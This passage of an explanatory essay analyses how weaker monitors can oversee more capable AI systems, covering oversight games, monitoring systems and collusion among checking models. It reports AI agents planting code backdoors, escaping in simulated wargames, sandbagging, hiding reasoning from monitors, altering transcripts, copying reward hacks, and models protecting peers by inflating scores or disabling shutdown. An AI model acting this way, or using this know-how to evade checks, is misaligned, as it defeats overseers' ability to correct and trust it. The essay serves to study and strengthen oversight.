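These ratings measure skill at one game. For general ability, Engels and colleagues use ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. A 400-point gap there means voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. The stronger model might evade a weaker monitor more or less often than that, because general ability may add a lot or very little to a model's skill at evading or detecting.

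Engels and colleagues propose that this relationship has three phases. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game at all. Above that level, its skill rises linearly with ability until it plays so well that more ability makes no difference, as with perfect tic-tac-toe players. They tested this on a counting game in which players take turns raising a total by one to four, and the first to reach 21 wins. Language models wrote programs to play it, and their ratings roughly followed the three phases.

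The slope of the middle phase matters a great deal for monitoring. For example, a Guard that would lead a Houdini of equal general ability by 200 points might face one whose general rating is 400 points above its own.

| Evasion skill gained per 100 points of general ability | Houdini's lead in the game | Guard's chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −200 | 76% |
| 50 | 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 200 | 24% |
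| 150 | 400 | 9% |

The same capability gap can therefore be manageable on one task and hopeless on another.

### Four games of oversight

Engels and colleagues ran four games that resemble parts of real oversight. The last column of the table gives their estimate of how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points more capable than the first Guard, with the number of intermediate overseers that works best.

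| Game | The Guard's task | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer in a group by discussion and voting | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two AI debaters argue opposite sides | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw deliberately hidden in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Guard | 9.4% |

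The other games' lower figures may represent more skill than Debate's much higher one. A judge guessing at random in Debate would be right half the time, while a Guard playing at random would almost never win the other games.

On most of the debate question sets, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained almost nothing, probably because each debater faced an equally capable opponent. Overseers would want this pattern in any task, because improving the monitor would then help even if the monitored AI also became more capable.

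The Backdoor Code game is closest to what a company's monitor does. The Houdini altered a program so that it still passed its original tests but gave a wrong answer on one input the Houdini chose. The Houdini won if the Guard didn't flag the program. The Guards started with an advantage, and even the strongest Houdinis did not win much more than half their games against the weakest Guards. But a Houdini's skill rose steeply with general ability, while a Guard's hardly rose.

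That rise is less alarming because it came from stronger models producing working backdoors more often, not from disguising them better. Once models write working code nearly every time, this source of improvement runs out, so the 10% estimate could be too pessimistic. It could also be too optimistic, because these backdoors were simple and often obvious to a human reader, whereas a real one might be spread over several files.

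The Wargames result is the hardest to interpret. In each of five simulated months, the AI and its monitor each sent five actions to a third model, which narrated what happened and decided at the end whether the AI had escaped. In 12% of the transcripts, the narrator made up the same scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma, for the AI to manipulate. Stronger AIs escaped no more often than weaker ones, which may have as much to do with how the narrator tells the story as with how hard it is to escape.

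All four estimates extend straight lines fitted to models from 2025 and earlier, such as GPT-4o, which had been told to misbehave. The slopes could be different for newer models. A model that had acquired a harmful goal in training might also behave differently from one prompted to misbehave.

### When a chain of overseers helps

If the capability gap is too wide for one monitor, developers could use a chain of them. A trusted model would oversee a slightly more capable one, which would then become the trusted monitor for the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances at each step.

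Suppose the most capable system is 800 points above the first monitor, and both evasion and detection improve point for point with general ability. The table compares a task where the Guard has a 400-point head start with one where it has none.

| Steps in the chain | Success with a 400-point head start | Success with no head start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
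| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

With four steps, each Guard faces a system 200 points more capable than itself. A head start of 400 points puts the Guard 200 ahead, so it wins 76% of the time, and the chance of winning all four steps is 33%. With eight steps, each win is more likely, but winning all eight is less likely than winning all four. Without a head start, the Guard is behind at every step, so adding steps lowers the overall chance of success.

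Engels and colleagues find the same pattern more generally. When the monitor and the monitored AI improve at the same rate, a chain of oversight helps only if monitoring is the easier job at equal ability. In Backdoor Code, where the monitored AI improves faster, two steps of oversight work best over a limited range of ability gaps, and one step works best beyond that range.

Winning one of these games also doesn't make a system trustworthy. If the Guard finds a hidden backdoor, it blocks one attack, but the discovery also shows that the overseen model plants backdoors, so nobody would want to promote that model to monitor. If the Guard finds nothing, the model may be honest or may have hidden a backdoor well. A developer would therefore need a way to correct each model before the next step, and the games don't test one.

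A chain that works once may have to work again for the next generation of models. Engels and colleagues give a formula for the case where any failure is permanent. If a developer repeats the process every six months and each attempt has a 90% chance of success, the chance that none has failed drops below half at the seventh attempt, after three and a half years. With the 51.7% success rate estimated for Debate, it drops to 27% after two attempts. A purchasing firm can usually recover from a bad order, so it has more room for error.

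### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

Developers already rely on AI monitors. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, March 2026) described a system in which GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed the tool use and reasoning of OpenAI's internal coding agents and passed suspicious sessions to human reviewers. Because it reviewed sessions after they had ended, it could help people respond to a problem but could not interrupt one.

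OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes an expanded system, with four automated layers followed by a human response. The first layer uses activation probes, small detectors that read signals inside the model instead of the text it writes. The next three are a reviewer based on an AI model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, in that order. OpenAI wants its staff to be able to intervene before an incident escalates. It tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic.

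*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood in July, when the company was already changing it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, states that the company now monitors everything Astra and similar models do internally, including their written reasoning.

OpenAI also monitors Astra for outside customers whenever the model uses tools, which it says takes significant computing power. According to *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's documentation for these customers, the monitor reviews reasoning and actions without delaying them and can stop a conversation. A purchasing agent could therefore send a payment before the monitor stopped the conversation. A firm that wanted more protection could hold large payments until the review was finished and let everything else go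 through immediately.

OpenAI's arrangement uses several kinds of detector, so it isn't a pure case of a weak, trusted model watching a strong one. People still decide whether an alert is serious enough to take authority away from the AI, which is the most important decision in a partial delegation.

### Too many alerts

Those people can examine only a limited number of alerts. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested five models as monitors on records of AI agents' work, which people had already labeled for misbehavior. When the monitors were set to flag 5% of the records without misbehavior, the best caught nearly all cases of cheating on a task and about 80% of sandbagging cases.

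This is good detection, but serious misbehavior is probably rare, so most alerts would be false. Suppose a company runs 100,000 sessions and ten of them contain sabotage. A monitor with these error rates would raise eight real alerts and about 5,000 false ones. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take one person about five months. A second, independent check with the same error rates could reduce this work by screening the alerts first. Only about 250 false alerts would remain, but the two checks together would catch 64% of the sabotage instead of 80%.

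Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehavior is, but not when nearly every case has to be caught. They also tried two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, which refused to review the records. A different prompt might have persuaded them, but a firm can't assume that a more capable monitor will do the job.

When METR investigated the Hugging Face breach, it had more material than people could read and no reviewer that was both capable enough and known to be trustworthy. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long or close to it, so METR's staff had AI models do much of the reading, at a cost of roughly $400,000. One of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had itself played a part in the breach. As Hall and Thompson recount, METR warned that the model often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript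 it was reviewing, and that METR's methods would not have held up if the AI reviewers had been deceptive.

### Readable reasoning

A weak monitor has a large advantage over a strong agent because the agent usually writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it acts. A monitor might not be able to work out why the purchasing agent placed six steel orders in one afternoon, but it can easily understand a note in the agent's reasoning that smaller orders will avoid the approval step. In one case that all of Hall and Thompson's auditors caught, OpenAI's o3 rewrote the function that graded its work and wrote in its reasoning that the scorer would now treat every submission as correct.

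In 2025, researchers from several laboratories warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the opportunity to monitor models by reading their reasoning is fragile, and that developers could lose it by changing how they train or build models. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) connected this warning to reports in September that OpenAI had used a technique called recurrent depth in Astra. The technique can improve performance and lower costs, but it lets a model do more of its thinking without writing it down.

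OpenAI's own tests also found that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could sandbag without detection, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. Transformer describes a test in which only Astra could answer one question while writing its reasoning about something else. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was "deeply worried" by the trend, because this kind of monitoring has no good substitute yet.

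OpenAI gives some reasons for reassurance. Most of these results come from tests in which researchers asked Astra to hide things, and OpenAI found no sign of messages concealed in innocent-looking text. It thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that take little reasoning, since a model still has to write out its reasoning for hard ones. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor.

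The drop in flags is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the older model broke the rules 100 times and the monitor caught 80 of them. If the new model gets 40 flags, it may have broken the rules 50 times and been caught at the same rate, or 100 times and been caught half as often. OpenAI's other tests support the first explanation, but fewer flags can't establish it while the monitor's view is getting worse.

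Agents may also alter the record. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated after the Hugging Face breach, and could not rule out more skillful ones it had missed. Henry favors activation probes because they don't depend on what an agent chooses to write. But he also cites researchers who reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, though they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training. A purchasing firm that rents a closed model can't install a probe, so it depends on its vendor for this kind of monitoring.

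If models stopped writing readable reasoning, a monitor would have to judge an agent by its actions alone. The monitor would lose much of its advantage, even if neither system's general abilities had changed.

### How large a gap is too large

Limits on each action can make up for a weak monitor when harm builds up slowly. Suppose the purchasing agent can do serious damage only by placing 20 bad orders, and the monitor has a 9% chance of catching each one. If those chances are independent, the monitor has an 85% chance of catching at least one. But if it misses the first order because it can't detect the trick, it will probably miss the other 19 for the same reason. Tight limits also can't help when a single action, such as copying the firm's passwords to an outside server, does all the damage.

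When a monitor has to catch the attempt itself, how much more capable the agent can be depends on the monitor's head start, which is its lead over an agent of equal general ability. The purchasing firm's monitor needs a 70-point lead to catch 60% of attempts. If its head start is 200 points, and the agent's skill at evasion rises point for point with its general ability, it can monitor an agent up to 130 points more capable than itself. If its head start is less than 70 points, it is inadequate even for an agent of equal ability. Catching 99% of attempts would take a lead of about 800 points, which few tasks are likely to offer.

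Nobody has measured the head start for real purchasing, coding or security work, so no one can name a single safe gap below 400 points. At 400 points the evidence no longer supports the arrangement, because Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight would succeed less than 60% of the time in all four games, even with the best chain of overseers.

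## Independent AI systems that check one another

A trusted monitor is usually weaker than the system it watches, so it may not keep up with it. Overseers could instead have several highly capable systems check one another, without having to trust any single one. This works only if the systems don't collude and don't all miss the same things.

Suppose the purchasing firm adds critics that review its agent's orders, and each critic exposes 30% of the bad ones. With one critic, a bad order gets through 70% of the time. With two critics that fail independently, it gets through 49% of the time, and with three, 34%. The agent complies as long as a bad order's chance of getting through is no more than 40%, so three mediocre critics are enough. But if all three are copies of one model and miss the same orders, the chance stays at 70%.

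### Drexler's case that designers can prevent collusion

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, the researcher Eric Drexler proposes dividing large tasks into separate roles. Some AI systems compete to propose and criticize plans. People choose a plan with advice from other systems. Specialized agents carry it out, and further systems monitor the work and report to people. Drexler argues that people wrongly picture advanced AI as a single entity, or as a group that would act like one.

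Drexler lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six opposite ones that make it harder. The last column applies them to the purchasing firm.

| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | What the firm could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few systems | Many systems | Use several critics |
| A plot that can survive a defector | A plot that any defector can ruin | Let any critic send an order to a manager |
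| Similar systems | Systems with different histories and opposing goals | Buy critics from different vendors and reward them for finding faults |
| Free communication | A few narrow channels | Hide each critic's reports from the others |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | One-off decisions that are hard to observe | Start every review with no memory of earlier ones |
| Shared knowledge of all this | Little shared knowledge | Don't tell critics who else will review an order |

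He adds that designers have ordinary reasons to want most of this. Competing proposals tend to be better, and a model that doesn't change between problems gives more stable results. A firm is more likely to keep a safeguard that also improves its purchasing.

Drexler's argument is about systems that answer questions, not agents that act on their own. The purchasing agent acts on its own, but its critics don't need to, because each can read one order, write one report and stop.

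### Would capable systems cooperate anyway?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks this underestimates such systems. He considers it hubris to expect to stop 20 systems much smarter than people from cooperating if they would all gain more that way than by exposing one another. They might not need to communicate. Each could work out how the others were likely to reason, and cooperate if it expected enough of them to do the same.

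Suppose 20 AI systems know about a plot, and each can stay silent or report it. If all 20 stay silent, each gets 10. A system that reports gets a reward of 3 and ruins the plot, which leaves the silent ones with nothing. Staying silent is worthwhile for a system only if there is at least a 30% chance that all 19 others will stay silent too. If they decide independently, each of them has to be about 94% likely to stay silent. If there were only one other system, it would have to be only 30% likely to stay silent.

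This favors Drexler's large, varied groups. But if the systems are so alike that they always make the same choice, each can count on the others' silence and the plot succeeds. A larger prize also helps the plotters. If success is worth 1,000 to each system instead of 10, each of the 19 needs to be only about 74% likely to stay silent.

*What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar point about rewards, using the example of a few children who govern a city of feuding sociopaths and pay anyone who informs on a plot. The payments work only until the sociopaths can seize the treasure chest. Misaligned AI systems would be most tempted to seize power when humans were about to finish building an aligned superintelligence, because the systems would never get another chance. The page also argues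 that adding more AI systems mostly makes the weak point harder to find.

Drexler replies that he needs only one combination of systems that would not collude, while his critics must show that every combination would. He quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2015 that the case for inevitable collusion depended on many unstated assumptions and that he couldn't assess it until someone stated them. Yudkowsky accepts that some set of 20 superintelligences would include a defector, but he doubts that current training methods would produce such a set, or that weaker systems that don't cooperate could achieve enough before stronger ones arrive. Drexler would have the weaker systems design and test defenses, so that these were in place before the stronger systems arrived.

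Drexler seems right that collusion isn't inevitable. But a firm needs to know whether its own systems are colluding, and a month without reports could mean either that the orders were fine or that the critics were hiding the agent's bad ones. The firm could plant some bad orders and count how many each critic reports. This would expose careless critics, but a very capable critic might recognize the planted orders and report only those.

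Another participant in this discussion accepts that Drexler's argument holds for large, carefully designed groups but expects collusion to become nearly certain in an unconstrained game between two superintelligent players. A debate between two AI systems is a game of this kind. In the reporting game, a debater has to predict only one other system, and in some proposals that system is a copy of the debater.

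Large groups also have a weakness, because they are more likely to contain enough systems willing to join a plot. One critic illustrated this with dictators who purge their inner circles to keep them small. Suppose a plot needs five willing systems and nobody else can stop it. If each system is 20% likely to be willing, a group of five has a 0.03% chance of containing enough plotters, but a group of 20 has a 37% chance. Adding systems therefore makes people safer only if a single honest system can stop the plot.

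### Isolated superintelligences that verify one another

*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) proposes much stricter isolation. Several very different superintelligences each run in a sealed "box". They can't communicate with humans, and they can contact one another only through a log that records every submission. A system can submit a proof that it is aligned, ask to modify itself, judge the others' submissions, or report a hidden message. It can't see the other systems' judgments.

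Correct judgments raise a system's reputation. A system caught hiding a message is permanently shut down, and the system that reported it gains a very large amount of reputation. A system can leave its box only if it has a high reputation and several high-reputation systems accept its proof.

The protocol finds the largest group of systems that consistently agree with one another and treats the group's majority view as the truth, without a human deciding which judgments are correct. Negozio compares this to a professor whose students claim to have missed an exam because of a flat tire. The professor separates them and asks which tire it was, because honest students will agree while liars have to guess.

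Suppose two honest systems each judge 90% of items correctly, with independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Negozio assumes that any pair with a dishonest member has a 50% chance of agreeing on each item. With ten systems and 200 items, Negozio's theorem gives at least a 98.9% chance that a cutoff of 66% agreement will separate the honest systems from the rest.

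The protection depends mostly on the coin-flip assumption, which could easily be false. Two dishonest systems that accept every proof would always agree, even without communicating. A more careful dishonest system could judge 190 items as well as an honest one does and lie only about the ten that would release misaligned systems. It would still agree with an honest system about 78% of the time, so it would join the trusted group. Honest members could outvote it only while they remained a majority.

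Negozio also treats an unreported hidden message as one that nobody received. But a system could read it and stay silent, so the protocol works only if the reward for reporting is worth more to that system than the plot.

Negozio recognizes several limitations, including that the protocol doesn't explain how to build the boxes or make the systems different enough. Adding boxes also raises the risk of escape. If each of ten boxes had an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one failed would be about 40%. The protocol also isn't partial delegation in the usual sense, because humans take no part in verification and the protocol gives them no way to put a released system back.

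### When different models make the same mistakes

Checks can also fail together when no system is trying to deceive anyone. Three monitors that each miss 20% of breaches would all miss only 0.8% if they were independent. But suppose half of each monitor's misses come from a shared blind spot, so that 10% of breaches are invisible to all of them. Each monitor misses about 11% of the remaining 90%, and the chance that all three miss a breach is

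0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11³ ≈ 0.10.

That is about 13 times the rate for independent monitors. Adding seven more monitors with the same blind spot would hardly help, because at least 10% of breaches would still get past all ten.

Researchers describe this overlap with a correlation, which is 0 if two systems' errors are independent and 1 if they always err on the same items. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide roughly as much information as

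n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In the blind-spot example, ρ is about 0.44.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same average correlation among six frontier models that had to pick the better of two responses. Three of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, came from different companies. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but the three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

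Models also make correlated errors on other tasks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three companies' models on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters.

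| Panel | Study | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten judges based on five open-weight models | Hossain and colleagues | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Six frontier models | Hossain and colleagues | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Three frontier models from different companies | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine models from seven families | Kohli | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Three companies' models making forecasts | *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 0.77 | 1.2 |

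Some of the overlap in errors in Kohli's study may reflect ambiguous sentences. The study counted the answer that most of 100 people chose as correct, and on many items those people disagreed. But Kohli estimates that shared difficulty explains only about 7% of the gap between the panel's 72% accuracy and the roughly 94% that independent voting would have achieved.

Several studies suggest that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*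 (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend across 130 models, using a measure that corrects for accuracy because two good models often agree just by both being right.

The trend may not continue. These studies compare stronger models with weaker ones, mostly on multiple-choice questions, and nobody has established why the mistakes converge. Hossain and colleagues tested one possible cause, a common method of training models on preferences, and found that it slightly reduced the correlation in small models.

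More capable models also make fewer mistakes, which can outweigh the overlap in their errors. Based on the averages in Hossain's study, two small open-weight judges would both be wrong on about 16% of items, and two of the three frontier judges on about 5%. But a purchasing agent's bad orders aren't a random sample. If the agent has learned which errors its critics miss, or misses the same ones itself, far more than 5% of its bad orders could get past both.

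Changing vendors does little to reduce the overlap. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Adding weaker models helped more, because the correlation between a frontier model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. Six frontier and five small models together were equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, twice the figure for the six frontier models alone.

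The mixed panel's majority vote was 91.5% accurate, slightly below the 93.3% of the three frontier models from different companies. But instead of having its monitors vote, a firm can let any one of them send an order to a manager for review. An older, weaker monitor will then add some false alarms, but it may also catch orders that all the stronger ones miss. This is a reason to keep a trusted monitor even after it has become too weak to do the job alone.

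### How cheating spreads through a group

Systems that start out different can become more alike by reading one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code just to satisfy a test and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified.

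When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which automatically labeled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The record could have influenced them by showing that cheating was allowed or by showing how to do it, and Vaid found evidence for both. Permission increased cheating even when there was no cheat to copy. When single agents read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and were not told this. Seeing a cheat also had an effect without permission. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats also cheated.

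The reviewer in that experiment did its job very well. The harm came from leaving rejected work where other agents could read it, which supports Drexler's limits on communication. When the purchasing firm's critic catches the agent splitting a large order, the critic should report it to a manager and not record it in a memory that other agents use.

However, complete silence would also prevent honest agents from warning the others. When the cheat had no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. Warnings worked much less well once the record showed the cheat as accepted: 82% of agents then cheated despite one warning. A firm could let its critics warn the agents but not talk freely, and withhold its approval until the critics have had time to give their warnings.

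Vaid also ran networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbors and one planted agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how much cheating spreads depends a great deal on the task.

Whether an agent copies a cheat or reports it also depends on the model. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. The 94% figure is therefore not a general rate for AI agents. This variation is a reason to mix vendors even if their models make similar mistakes, because one model may report a cheat that another would copy.

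The agents cheated in a record that everyone could read, and Vaid found no shared plan against the people running the experiment, so this was not collusion. But such behavior could affect a firm in a similar way to collusion. If three critics all learn from a shared log that managers approve split orders, they might all stop reporting those orders.

### Models that protect other models

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have found behavior closer to collusion. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model they tested sometimes acted to protect another model, for example by making deliberate errors or disabling a shutdown process. Some inflated the scores of a model they were grading so that it would not be shut down, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song said the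 prompt never mentioned protecting other models.

The models may not have intended to collude. Duke University's *I'm sorry Hal I can't say that* (2026) suggests that they could have absorbed human ideas about loyalty from their training data. Safety training against causing harm might also have made a model reluctant to help delete another. In either case, one model could protect another that had done nothing in return and had no plan of its own.

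A critic that wants to protect the purchasing agent can do so on its own, without predicting what the other critics will do, so it avoids the obstacle in the reporting game. Adding critics will help only if some of them don't tend to protect the agent. The firm can also remove the reason for protecting an agent by not telling critics what will happen to it if it scores poorly.

To collude deliberately, the systems would also have to share an aim that conflicted with their overseers' and cooperate to pursue it. The closest real case is probably the Hugging Face breach, but most of the activity there came from copies of one model, which were not supposed to be checking each other.

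The experiments show that checks between AI systems can fail without any agreement to cheat. They don't show whether varied, well-separated systems would collude if they had a great deal to gain, which is what Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree about. Even a clear result from current models would not settle that disagreement, because Yudkowsky's objection is about systems much more capable than people. A more informative experiment would reward systems from different vendors for covering for one another and offer a competing reward for reporting one another. Researchers could vary the number of systems, how similar they are, and whether they can communicate, and repeat the experiment with each new generation of models.

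### When the monitors come from the monitored population

Honest monitors today may not stay a majority, because developers keep copying, changing and retiring AI systems. Mohseni models what happens when some variants are misaligned and others are set to catch them. An aligned variant leaves a share x_a of its resources to humans and keeps 1 − x_a. A misaligned variant leaves them nothing, but monitors catch it with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources, so on average it keeps 1 − σq. If variants spread in proportion to what they keep, misaligned ones gain ground whenever

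σq < x_a.

With monitors from outside the population, q doesn't depend on how many variants are misaligned. With monitors from inside it, q falls as misalignment spreads, because Mohseni assumes that misaligned monitors catch nobody. If z is the misaligned share of the population, and q₀ is the detection rate when every monitor is aligned, then q = q₀(1 − z). The two kinds of variant spread equally fast when σq₀(1 − z) = x_a, which gives a tipping point of

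z† = 1 − x_a / (σq₀).

Below this share, misaligned variants die out. Above it, they take over. The table uses x_a = 0.2 and σ = 0.8.

| Detection rate (q₀ for inside monitors, q for outside ones) | Tipping point with inside monitors | Result with outside monitors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | Misaligned variants die out |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | Misaligned variants die out |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | Misaligned variants die out |
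| 0.2 | None: misaligned variants always spread | Misaligned variants always spread |

When the detection rate falls from 0.5 to 0.3, perhaps because newer systems are better at hiding what they do, the population can tolerate only a third as many misaligned variants. Outside monitors with a detection rate of 0.3 would still be enough, however many variants were misaligned. Mohseni therefore recommends using monitors from outside the population they watch.

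This advice is harder to follow when the capability gap is large. With these numbers, outside monitors need a detection rate above 0.25, which weak ones may not reach. If their rate is only 0.2, inside monitors with a rate of 0.5 are better as long as fewer than half the variants are misaligned.

In practice, a population could pass the tipping point in a day, leaving people less time to notice than if misaligned variants spread gradually, as Mohseni's do. If 60% of a firm's agents and monitors run on one vendor's model, a single bad update could raise z from 0 to 0.6, which is above every tipping point in the table. Using several vendors and updating their models on different days would make such a jump less likely.

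Assuming that misaligned monitors catch nobody means assuming that they collude, or at least cover for one another. If rewards for exposing faults led them to report half as many breaches as aligned monitors do, then q = q₀(1 − z/2), and the tipping point would double. It would rise from 0.17 to 0.33 at q₀ = 0.3, and from 0.5 to 1 at q₀ = 0.5, where misaligned variants would die out from any starting share below 100%.
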